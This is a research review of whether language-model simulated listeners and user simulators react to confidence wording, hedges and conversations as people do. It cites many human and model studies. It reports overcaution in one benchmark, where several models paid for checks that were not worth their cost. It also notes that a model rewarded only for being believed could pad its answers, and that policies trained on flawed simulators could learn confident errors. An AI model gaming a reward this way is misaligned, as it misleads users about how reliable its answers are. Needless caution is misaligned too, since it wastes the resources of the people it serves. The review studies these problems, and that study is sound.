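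The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge raised the share of correct final answers by 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 points when the AI was right. If those effects held for a more accurate system, hedges placed at random would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 74 per cent. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but most systems in use today would probably be above both thresholds on everyday questions.

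### What models know and what people think they know

Hedges are more useful if they track the model's chance of being right. A model's internal probabilities carry some information about that chance, but its ordinary answers convey little of it to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 Americans each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers.

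The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance). People who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. How much they overestimated it depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right.

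In a second set of experiments, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For one model, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, but people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read the long explanations (an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the briefest versions). A model rewarded only for being believed could therefore learn to pad its answers.

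Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The analysis also can't show how people would adapt to a system whose wording was consistently reliable, since no participant had used one.

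### Doubt in the right and the wrong places

Two experiments from 2026 directly tested reliable and unreliable confidence signals. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI adviser that displayed confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20 per cent, and miscalibrated ones by only 2 per cent. Participants tended to accept wrong advice when the score was high and to reject correct advice when it was low.

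*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found a similar pattern with verbal hedges. In the study's task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI that can't see the target pattern picks one. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time.

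| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

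With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges placed with knowledge of the correct answer helped about as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were often misplaced, and people's acceptance of correct moves fell from 87 to 49 per cent when those moves were hedged. That drop was measured on only 13 moves, but it fits the general pattern that people respond to a hedge whether or not it is justified. A simulated judge therefore needs to reproduce how misplaced hedges hurt people's decisions as well as how justified hedges help them.

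### Plain statements, detail and prior beliefs

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* that more confident wording is not always more persuasive. They asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, high-confidence ones contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither.

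On average, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged responses, 13.2 after emphatic ones and 15.6 after plain ones. Compared with hedged responses, only plain ones made people significantly more likely to change sides. The reported tests compare plain and emphatic wording with hedged wording but not with each other, so plain wording's advantage over emphatic wording is less certain. This result still matters for simulated listeners because models often answer without hedging or emphasis. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues left plain statements out of their game because earlier work had shown that people rarely override them. A simulated listener that treats a plain statement as halfway between certainty and doubt would probably underestimate how readily people believe it.

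Responses with more facts, sources and statistics also moved beliefs further. People who already held a strong view moved less. In a study of visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36 per cent when they were most confident. The analysis was exploratory and covered just 27 people. A listener instructed to know nothing about the world can only represent people at the unsure end of this range.

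People also misread answers. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study misidentified the AI's side in about 10 per cent of cases, and their beliefs moved away from its position in 19 per cent, most often after a hedged response. A simulated judge that understands every sentence perfectly would not reproduce some of this behaviour.

### What "possible" and "likely" mean to readers

Many hedges express a rough probability, and researchers have asked people for decades what numbers they attach to such words. The averages are fairly stable. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies and puts "possible" at 46 per cent and "very likely" at 85 per cent. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how the public reads health information and put "very likely" at 84 per cent.

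Readers differ widely in how they interpret words that express uncertainty. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) likewise notes that human studies have not found a stable numerical meaning for the word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, users of avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean anything from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent, and 10 of 19 professional forecasters put it at 50 per cent or less.

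Each person tends to interpret a word like "likely" more consistently than different people do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, gives the example of one reader who always takes "likely" to mean at least a 50 per cent chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75 per cent. If a model uses "likely" when it is 60 per cent sure, the first reader understands it correctly and the second is misled. No wording can be perfectly calibrated for both readers, and training with a simulated listener that has a single typical interpretation would not reveal the problem.

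People also interpret a probability word differently depending on what it describes. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned higher probabilities to the same phrase when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. The seriousness of the event matters too. In work by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, even though the two were equally common. This is likely because listeners suspect that a speaker is softening bad news out of politeness. It is less clear whether people expect an AI to be tactful in this way.

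Official definitions don't settle how readers interpret words like "rare". European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that affect between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of patients, but readers in Andreadis and colleagues' review took it to mean 10 per cent on average, at least 100 times the official rate. In 10 of the 12 groups asked, most people preferred to see numbers, alone or alongside words. Most of this research concerns the chance of an event, such as a side effect, and readers may interpret the same words differently when an AI uses them to describe its confidence in an answer.

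### Where the human studies disagree

People relied less on an AI that expressed doubt in these experiments, but the size of the effect varied widely. The difference between strong and weak markers was at least 75 points in the trivia game, while a hedge in the medical experiment reduced agreement by 6 to 14 points. The comparison is imperfect because the medical experiment compared doubt with plain wording rather than with expressions of certainty. But the main reason for the gap is probably that the trivia players had little information besides the marker, while the medical participants could read the whole answer, follow its links and search the web. A simulated listener that matched the trivia results perfectly could therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a hedge in a full answer.

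The studies also differ on whether doubt leads to better decisions. It did in the medical experiment, but not for Steyvers and colleagues' participants, even when the wording matched the model's confidence. Doubt may have helped the medical participants because they could look for a better answer, and those who had no AI did best. The other participants had to rely on their own knowledge to answer difficult exam questions.

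Trust and behaviour don't always change together. Kim and colleagues found that participants were less willing to use a system when it expressed doubt in the first person, but their ratings of its ability and honesty didn't change significantly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested general warnings about the risks of asking chatbots for health information. The warnings reduced trust, but people were about equally confident in deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5 with a warning and 3.97 without).

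### How far the results apply outside the experiments

Nearly all the participants in the experiments on AI wording were English-speaking crowd workers in the United States or Britain, and were not typical even of those countries. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 85 per cent had a university degree and 94 per cent reported at least moderate trust in AI. Kim and colleagues excluded the 38 per cent of responses that failed quality checks. This was sensible, but it removed careless readers, whom a deployed system would also have to serve.

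The stakes were also low. Players of the trivia game knew their score would not affect their pay, and nobody in the medical experiment was asking about their own symptoms. People with more to lose might check more often, but money alone may not change much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could get AI advice were much less likely to withhold an answer, and the advice made them more confident. Paying for accuracy reduced the increase in confidence but did not remove it.

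Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, with an AI that was wrong unusually often or, in Wu and colleagues' factual task, never wrong. Over months of use, people find out whether a system's confidence is justified, and this may change how they respond to it. Ulmer and colleagues report that confident human speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. Logs of real conversations cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next and contain little evidence of what users believe or later decide.

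## Do simulated listeners react to confidence as people do?

Simulated listeners generally accept confident wording more often than hesitant wording, as people do, but in those tested so far the size of the difference is far from the human one. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and Hu, who reran the trivia game about relying on an AI agent with seven open language models as the players. They compared the models' reliance rates with the 15 human rates that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had published, one for each combination of five subjects and three strengths of wording.

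### Two ways to ask a model

In the sampled protocol, a model had to answer each prompt with RELY or LOOK_UP. A language model picks its words partly at random, so repeating the game gives the percentage of times it chose each answer. Each model played 48 rounds of 90 questions. In every round, four questions per subject had a strong confidence marker, ten had a moderate one and four had a weak one, the same proportions as in the human study.

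In the A/B protocol, the prompt offers two options, A and B, and the researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next output, instead of having it write a decision. Models can favour a letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers asked every question twice, once with A meaning "rely" and once with B. If a model gives "rely" a probability of 60 per cent in one order and 30 per cent in the other, its balanced rate is the average, 45 per cent. This precaution was necessary because swapping the options changed the rates by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model, and by up to 25 points for one combination of subject and wording.

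The choice of protocol can change the conclusion, as it did for Qwen 7B, the only model tested with both. With strong markers, it relied on the agent more often for questions on world religions than for college maths in the sampled protocol (30 against 5 per cent), but less often in the A/B protocol (0.4 against 37 per cent). The two protocols also used different phrases and matched them to questions differently, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

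### The right order at the wrong level

The small models in the sampled protocol tended to make the same decision whatever the wording. Qwen 0.5B always looked the answer up. Phi 3.5 relied on the agent for 95 per cent of college maths questions when the marker was strong and 83 per cent when it was weak. Mistral 7B relied on the agent for 10 per cent of them with a strong marker and none with a weak one.

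The larger models in the A/B protocol responded more to the wording. The table gives their reliance rates in two subjects, in per cent, and the effect of wording (the strong rate minus the weak rate) in percentage points.

| Listener | Maths, strong | Maths, weak | Effect | Law, strong | Law, weak | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.6 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 37.1 | 1.4 | 35.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
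| Qwen 32B | 74.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 55.2 | 0.9 | 54.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small | 43.2 | 13.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 7.3 | 26.1 |

Mistral Small's rates were closest to the human ones overall, but the effect of wording in college maths was only 29.7 points, compared with 75.5 in people. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from strong wording, for which its rates are 35 to 51 points too low, while its rates for weak wording are within 9 points of the human rates in every subject. A developer who used it as a listener would greatly underestimate how often people accept a confident wrong answer.

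Checking a simulated listener on only one subject can be misleading. In college maths, the wording of confidence affects Qwen 32B almost exactly as much as it affects people, but in law it has almost no effect on the model.

Qwen 72B reproduced the order of the 15 human rates fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means the same order), but its rates were wrong by 30.9 points on average. Guessing the overall human average of about 50 per cent for every combination would have given a smaller average error, 27.2 points. The rank correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignores the subject and puts strong wording above moderate and moderate above weak would score 0.94.

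These errors would matter even in a training method that only needs to know whether people accept an answer. Suppose a developer counts an answer as accepted when the listener's reliance rate is above 30 per cent. With Qwen 72B as the listener, moderately worded maths answers pass, at 49 per cent, and confidently worded law answers fail, at 2 per cent. People rely more on the confident law answers, at 83 per cent compared with 59 per cent for the moderate maths answers. A policy trained with this simulated listener would receive no penalty for confident mistakes about law, because those answers would be counted as rejected.

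### Small differences between subjects

Wang and Hu also tested whether the models reproduced how people's reliance varied by subject. At the same strength of wording, the human rates differed by an average of only 4.6 points between pairs of subjects.

The researchers compared the models' errors on these differences with two benchmarks. The first is the error from predicting no difference between subjects, which averages 4.6 points. The second is how much the differences would change if the human study were repeated with a new group of 50 people. To estimate this, the researchers drew pairs of artificial samples from the published rates. The subject differences in the two samples disagreed by about 3.5 points.

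Every model that relied on the agent at least some of the time did worse than the rule that ignores the subject. The average error was 8.3 points for Mistral Small and 19.6 for Qwen 72B. Qwen 0.5B's was 4.6, because it always looked the answer up and so, like the rule, predicted no differences. A developer who compared the models on this score alone would have picked Qwen 0.5B, even though it responded the same way every time.

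The test can identify a bad simulator but can hardly confirm a good one, because only 1.1 points separate a rule that ignores the subject from a fresh human sample. Sampling error also leaves the direction of most differences in human reliance uncertain. Only eight of the 30 differences are clear, and in all eight people relied more on the agent in a mathematical subject than in philosophy, religion or law. Qwen 7B got seven of the eight directions right, but one in ten random reshufflings of the subject names would have done at least as well.

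### The label or the question?

In the human study, the agent described as a specialist in law answered only law questions. A difference between law and maths could therefore come from the label or from the questions. To separate these effects, Wang and Hu showed three of the models every question with each of the five labels, at each strength of wording and in both option orders. This took 2,700 prompts per model.

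The agent's label strongly affected how much Qwen 72B relied on it. With strong wording, the model relied on the maths agent for maths questions about 53 points more than on the law agent for law questions. For people, the same gap was 7 points. Changing only the label from law to maths raised the model's reliance by 21 points, averaged over all 90 questions.

The same average for Mistral Small was close to zero because the labels had opposite effects on different questions. A law label raised reliance on law questions and lowered it on others. Mistral Small's reliance was 13.3 points higher when the agent's specialty matched the question than when it did not. For Qwen 72B, the difference was 23.7 points.

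It is sensible for the models to prefer a specialist in the right field, but this doesn't show that they are more humanlike, because the people in the original study never saw an agent with the wrong specialty. The differences that remain after averaging over the labels come from the questions. The models may rely more on the agent when they find a question easy, or when they find it hard. Wang and Hu had no answer key, so they could not test either idea.

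### Personas and other repairs

Wang and Hu tried to make simulated listeners more realistic by writing eight personas, which varied in familiarity with trivia, how often they checked answers and how much they used chat assistants. For Phi 3.5, the personas cut the average error in the reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points and increased the effect of wording in college maths from 11.5 to 35.9 points. But the error in its differences between subjects grew from 10.3 to 17.2 points. Qwen 0.5B still never relied on the agent, and Mistral 7B's reliance rates in college maths barely changed.

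Personas also do little to stop simulated participants from knowing too much. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which uses simulated readers to improve science news, compares the share of questions that people and simulated readers answer correctly.

| Reader | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With a mix of personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
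| With a limited memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| With an "I don't know" option as well | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| Full simulator | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

The full simulator also uses verbalised sampling, in which a model lists several possible answers with their probabilities instead of giving only the most likely one. Changes to the simulator's structure thus improved it far more than role-play did. Even so, it gives too few wrong answers and too many "don't know" answers, so it under-represents people who hold a false belief. The comparison also covers only totals, which a simulator can match without getting the same questions wrong as people do.

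### Limits of the replication and tests of newer models

The replication depends on one table of 15 rates from 50 people. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did not release individual decisions or a record of which marker went with which question, so Wang and Hu reconstructed the assignments. Their artificial human samples also treat every decision as independent, although each person made many. These limitations make the small subject differences less certain, but they can't plausibly explain an error of more than 40 points in the effect of wording.

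The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Wang and Hu tested seven open models from 2024, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, ran in a compressed form that may have changed its responses. They tested no frontier model, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the game with one. Their results are therefore good evidence against using these seven models as listeners, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

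The closest test of newer models measures how well they decide when to rely on an imperfect partner. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with one or more unreliable partners. At each of three stages, the model chooses an action, such as delegating the work, checking it, helping or taking over. Each scenario specifies the cost of each action and how the partner's performance can change, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost over the rest of the task.

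GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 per cent of the scenarios. The other six models, which included GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 57 to 82 per cent. Many of their mistakes were overly cautious choices. In 32 scenarios where a check was not worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one of these scenarios, the check cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

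Some of these models also responded in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Chu and Huang showed each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in exactly the pairs where it should have, but in five pairs at least one of its choices was not the best one. For example, it chose a contract with more protection than the evidence justified after a partner's success, and an even more protective one after a failure.

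This benchmark can't show whether any of the models would make a good simulated listener. Its evidence about partners is stated rules and track records, not tone of voice, and it compares the models with an ideal decision-maker instead of with people. A model can come close to that ideal and still react differently from people. When Poelitz and colleagues showed people an AI's original messages about a puzzle, the people accepted 78 per cent of its wrong moves. A listener that made near-perfect decisions would reject most of those moves, so a policy trained against it would not learn which messages mislead people.

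### How models read confidence markers

Language models probably do notice tone, despite the low reliance rates in the trivia game. Recognising that a sentence sounds confident is a different task from deciding whether to act on it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a group of models rated how confident various statements sounded, and their combined ratings correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings.

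Models have also been fairly good for some time at attaching numbers to words such as "likely". In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 94 people and ten language models read sentences about what a named person believed, such as that it was unlikely to rain today. They then estimated how probable that person thought the event was. The sentences used 14 different expressions of uncertainty. For Gemini and GPT-4, the average estimate for an expression was within 4 to 5 points of the human average.

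Seven of the ten models agreed with the human population better than a typical individual did. This follows from how the researchers scored agreement and isn't evidence that the models were better than human. Each response's score was the share of people who had given the same number, so a model that always gives the most popular number gets the highest possible score. The models' answers were less spread out than people's, a pattern also found in simulated survey answers.

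The models' readings became less reliable when they could assess the claim themselves. Belem and colleagues repeated the task with true and false claims from trivia questions. The task was still to estimate what the speaker believed, so the truth of the claim should not have mattered. But the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false claims than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points.

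ChatGPT showed a similar bias when writing headlines in 2024. Belem and colleagues gave it two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a claim "probable". ChatGPT's headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism.

This bias is most harmful when a simulated listener recognises that an answer is false, which is also when its accuracy matters most. The wording will seem less confident to it than to a person who doesn't know the answer, so it will underestimate how many people the answer would fool. Hiding the answer removes this source of error, but it also prevents the listener from responding to the detail and reasoning that also persuade people.

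Newer models show the same broad pattern. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of probability without any surrounding statement. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. They also treated opposites more symmetrically, with average values for "likely" and "unlikely" that add up to about 96 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for people.

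The largest disagreement was over "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37. But the human figure comes from a synthesis of 20 older studies, and other estimates are higher. The pooled data in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* give 46 per cent, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, give 60 per cent, taken from Belem and colleagues' work. The models' figure is within the range of these human estimates, so this gap is poor evidence that they misjudge what people mean.

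Some small models do not even use probability words consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked each model to choose a word for a given probability and then, in a separate conversation, to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B missed by more than 25 points, the average error from answering 50 every time. Small models are tempting when a simulated listener has to read 100,000 responses, so this check is worth running before training starts.

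Even a model that reads a probability word consistently may choose differently when that word replaces a number. Wang, Lin and colleagues inferred each model's reading of a word from its choices between two lotteries with the same prize. One gave a stated chance of winning, say 70 per cent, and the other described the chance only as "likely". The model's implied value for "likely" is the stated chance at which it chose each lottery half the time. The researchers then replaced the numbers in a standard set of gambles with words that the model had treated as roughly equivalent. Many models chose differently, especially in how they weighed losses and probabilities. There was no matching human experiment, and people might do the same. But a developer can't assume that a model which translates "likely" correctly will also act on it as people do.

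### A model's own use of the same words

A model can interpret a word as people do and still use it unreliably in its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* measures how models use such words with a method called VOCAL. The researchers prompted models to include uncertainty markers in their answers, then fitted a value between 0 and 1 to each marker so that the values best predicted which answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of these values were far from those people give the same markers.

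| Marker | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The table's values describe how well GPT-4o's markers predicted whether its own answers were right, not how it reads the words when someone else uses them, although the paper presents the table as evidence that GPT-4o and people attach different meanings to the words. GPT-4o was also among the 19 models that kept the human order of the expressions, with "likely" above an even chance, so it can't take "likely" to mean the table's value of zero. The fitted values also depend on the questions. On a set of school maths problems, even the fitted values separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. With the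 human values, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance.

Other work also finds that models' uncertainty markers don't closely track their confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares the markers in a model's answers with its intrinsic confidence, estimated from how consistent its responses are. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average confidence for different markers mostly fell within a narrow range, so a reader could infer little about the model's confidence from which marker it used.

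A simulated listener has to interpret confidence words as people do, because training is supposed to make the policy use those words the way people understand them. A listener that used the VOCAL values would treat GPT-4o's "very likely" as a warning. It might spot wrong answers better than people can, but it would no longer represent people, who would believe the answer.

### Trust games

Researchers have also used a game from behavioural economics to compare trusting behaviour in people and language models. One player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a partner. The partner receives three times that amount and decides how much to send back. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, because the sender loses it if the partner returns nothing.

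In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play the sender, using 53 invented personas. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour closely matched people's. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, and people sent $6.00. Some of that money may reflect generosity rather than trust, so the researchers also used a version in which the partner can't return anything.

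| Sender | Partner can return money | Partner cannot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| GPT-4 | $6.90 | $6.30 | $0.60 |

The prospect of getting money back made both people and GPT-4 send more, the similarity that Xie and colleagues emphasise. But GPT-4's increase was only a quarter of the human one, and more than 90 per cent of what it sent can't reflect an expectation of repayment. The trivia game also showed an effect in the right direction but of the wrong size.

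Xie and colleagues also took the models' written reasoning as evidence that the amounts they sent were not arbitrary. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such explanations don't reliably show why a model acted as it did, and cites research in which models' stated reasoning did not match their final decisions. This weakens the claim that the models trusted for humanlike reasons, but it doesn't cast doubt on the amounts recorded.

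Later tests with newer models had mixed results. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured what share of the money 20 models expected a partner to return. Each model saw five past exchanges and predicted the share for the next one. Software then generated five new exchanges from that prediction, and the cycle repeated 30 times, until the result depended on the model's default assumption and not on the starting examples. GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to human data, in which partners return 37 per cent on average. The newer GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less. However, the human data record what partners returned, not what senders expected, so GPT-4.1 may simply be good at predicting what partners return.

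Models also resemble people in that their stated trust can differ from their behaviour. In *Social Priors* (2026), versions of a model given "antisocial" training scored lower than the original on a trust questionnaire but sent more money to a partner when they knew nothing about the partner's past behaviour. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all the models, when asked directly, gave human experts higher trust scores than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points on average. A simulated listener might therefore be too sceptical of an answer it is told comes from an AI, but because stated trust can differ from behaviour, only a test of its decisions could confirm this.

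Deciding how far to trust a described person is somewhat closer to judging a source. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), models and people decided, for example, how much money to lend someone or how many hours to let them babysit. Both generally trusted competent and honest people more. The models' decisions were more extreme and consistent, and they separated competence from integrity more than people did, who tended to form one overall impression of whether someone was good. If the same applies to answers, a simulated listener might not reproduce the way a friendly tone makes an AI seem more knowledgeable to people.

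A model that matched people perfectly in trust games could still be a poor judge of answers. The sender in the game predicts whether a partner will be fair, while a person reading an AI's answer decides whether it is correct. An honest source can be wrong, and a reader can often check an answer instead of relying on trust. The standard game also contains no wording to judge. In the role-played version in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), the sender moves first and knows nothing about the partner, so the amount sent depends only on the persona in the prompt. That game therefore doesn't test whether a model responds to the difference between "I'm certain it's" and "It could be", as a simulated listener must.

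## Do simulated users rate whole conversations as real users do?

People also form trust over a whole conversation, as an assistant makes mistakes and corrects them or fails to. Zhou and colleagues tested user simulators both at playing the user and at rating the assistant. They used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers by looking up and changing database records. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers gave the benchmark's 165 tasks to 451 people in the United States, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

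Each participant read a description of a customer and a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then chatted with the agent and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the researchers could measure how much the groups differed. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combined six comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for people compared with other people.

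| Component | What it compares | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much customers reveal, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and challenges | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
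| Ratings | Survey answers | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The first four components come from counting features of the customers' messages. The score for each feature is twice the smaller of the simulated and human values, divided by their sum, times 100. For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3 per cent of people's contained a polite expression, which gives a score of 48. The outcome score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The ratings score is 100 minus the average difference between simulated and human survey answers, as a percentage of the scale.

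The index averages six components, so a simulator's overall score can hide how it does on the one a developer needs. Claude 3 Haiku's survey answers were the closest to people's, scoring 78.3, but it ranked 26th of the 31 simulators overall because its messages were so unlike people's. The behavioural components are also a poor test of whether a simulated user has sensible standards. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told some simulators to approve broken work and tested how well different measures distinguished their conversations from ordinary ones. The behavioural part of the index had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

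### Inflated ratings

To examine ratings separately from behaviour, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey for the conversations that people had held. It rated the experience much higher than the participants did. Its answers averaged 1.11 steps higher on a three-step question about whether the agent felt human-like, more than half the range, and 0.83 steps higher on a five-step question about willingness to use the agent again, about a fifth of the range. Its overall scores were too high by 18 per cent of the range. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 steps.

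Inflation can't raise every rating equally on a scale with a maximum. When a real user would "absolutely" use the agent again, a simulated user can't give a higher rating, so inflation can raise only the ratings of conversations that left people less satisfied. An equal rise would do no harm, because training depends on which conversations score better than others, but this uneven rise favors the conversations that training most needs to mark down.

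A better model might not solve this, because it is hard to tell from a transcript how the user felt. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had 897 people shop for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one, and then rate their satisfaction and frustration at each turn. A language model's ratings of the conversations had a rank correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own, for both satisfaction and frustration. Human outsiders did no better (0.16 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration). The model agreed much more closely with the outsiders (0.58 and 0.49), so it is a better substitute for a bystander than for the user when rating a finished conversation.

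### After the agent makes a mistake

In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said didn't match. GPT-4o also changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of its messages, while people did so in 8.4 per cent of theirs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators tend to redirect the conversation politely where people complain or accuse.

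The evidence for this is weaker than for the inflated ratings. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the pattern, and they counted emotional words and changes of approach in all messages, not only those that followed an error. On a subset of 50 tasks, emotional words appeared in 1.3 per cent of people's messages, the same rate as for GPT-5-mini. People probably leave much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages.

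Newer simulators can have the opposite fault and argue too much. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models wrote the user's next message, and another model classified the real and simulated messages. The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back, by doubting or rejecting what the assistant said or by insisting on their own position.

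| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The results for the Claude models cover only about 200 conversations, and the figures leave out users who never replied. Even so, four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did.

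GPT-6 Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's false belief, Luna disputed the endorsement 58 per cent of the time, even though it was playing the person who held that belief. Real users disputed such endorsements 12 per cent of the time. These figures rely on a language model's judgements of what was correct, which a second model's judgements matched only moderately, but the difference is large.

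A reward based on such a simulator would penalise some errors that people accept. But a developer couldn't use it to find out which wrong answers mislead people, and the same is true of a simulated listener that knows too much.
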